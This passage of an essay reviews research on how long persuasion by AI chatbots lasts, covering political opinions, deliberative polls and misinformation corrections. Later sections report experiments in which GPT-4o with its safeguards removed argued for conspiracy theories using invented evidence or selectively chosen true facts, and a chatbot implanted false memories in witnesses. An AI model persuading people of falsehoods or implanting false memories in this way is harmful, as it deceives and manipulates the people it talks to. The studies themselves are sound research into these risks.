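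Political opinions drift back further. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) followed up with people five to ten months after a conversation about British policy. The effect of AI persuaders had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of human persuaders, some of them champion debaters, from 7.3 to 0.4. Changes in feelings may fade even faster. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Democrats talked for five minutes with a chatbot about how Republicans think, and most of the warmth they gained towards Republicans was gone within a week.

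The studies differ in too many other ways to show that corrections of fact last because they are true, while shifts of opinion fade because they aren't anchored to anything. The conspiracy believers heard replies to the specific evidence they had offered, and few of them would have read about their theory every day afterwards. Someone who changes her mind about taxation or immigration will soon hear from the news, her friends and her party again, and she may return to her old view as a result, whether or not the change was an improvement.

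People can also keep a corrected verdict without being able to reach it themselves. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that, over four weeks, people judged claims more accurately with an AI system's help but became no better at judging them on their own. Someone who has understood the card puzzle can work out the answer again next year, but someone who only remembers being told "E and 7" has to rely on her memory.

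### A weekend of hearing both sides

The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polls to find out what the public would think if it had a good chance to consider an issue. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, send them balanced briefing materials, and bring them together for a few days to talk in moderated small groups and question competing experts. They then survey the participants again.

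One of these polls, America in One Room, brought more than 500 registered voters together for a weekend in 2019 to discuss five national issues. Fishkin and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, compared them with a control group about a year later. The two groups still differed in how they intended to vote and how they actually voted. The researchers attribute this to the weekend making participants more politically engaged.

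If they are right, participants may have followed politics more closely for a year and changed their minds again, rather than simply holding on to the conclusions they reached that weekend. For someone who wants well-informed voters, this is probably better than a fixed verdict. The lasting difference does not show whether participants voted more correctly, since there is no answer key to check their votes against.

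### Whether falsehoods last as long

How long a change of mind lasts can help to separate true conclusions from false ones only if changes towards true conclusions last longer. Among the 92 debate judges, 19 had switched to the right answer and four to the wrong one. If the same share of each group kept their new answers for two months, 83% of the lasting switches would be to the right answer, the same as on the first day. If 60% of the switches to the right answer lasted but only 30% of the switches to the wrong one did, the figure would rise to about 90%, and the fact that a switch had lasted would be some evidence that the new answer was right.

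No experiment in this field has measured those two shares side by side. Immediately after a conversation, though, arguments for a false claim can persuade people as strongly as arguments against it. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards argue for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about. Belief rose by 13.6 points on average when the model promoted the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. However, arguments against the theory moved 16% of people by at least 40 points, compared with 7% for arguments in favour.

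Telling the model to use only accurate claims cut the effect of promoting a theory to 4.6 points, while the effect of arguing against it stayed at about 11 points. The model could still mislead people by choosing true but suggestive facts. People seem to be poor at noticing inaccurate claims. In the conversations Hackenburg and colleagues studied, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and the share of false claims had almost no relation to whether listeners thought their partner had made things up.

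The 2026 conspiracy experiments can't show how long the false beliefs would have lasted, because the researchers corrected them at once, as ethics required. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024) provides some related evidence. In that study, a chatbot interviewed witnesses and induced false memories on 36.4% of the points it tested, and the figure was 36.8% a week later. A false memory is not quite the same as a conclusion someone has been argued into, but the study shows that a falsehood from an AI system can last at least a week without fading. Among people who weren't interviewed, false memories rose from 10.8% to 20.4% over the same week.

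Immediate corrections left participants in the first experiment, on average, 5.8 points less sure of the conspiracy theory than when they started. One participant was initially 49% sure that the government was spraying chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. This rose to 99% after GPT-4o argued for the theory with invented evidence, then fell to 10% after a second conversation rebutted the false claims. In the last experiment, which used newer models, correcting the false claims again undid persuasion towards conspiracy theories, but persuasion away from them remained.

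A well-informed rebuttal therefore separated true persuasion from false, and nobody has shown that waiting can do the same. But the researchers in these experiments knew which claims were false and wrote the instructions for the rebuttals accordingly. An equally skilful rebuttal from a model allowed to lie might have undone the true persuasion too. The woman could look for a rebuttal about the Welsh speed limit that relies on the collision records, but for the lottery she would have to decide which of two opposing rebuttals was the correction.
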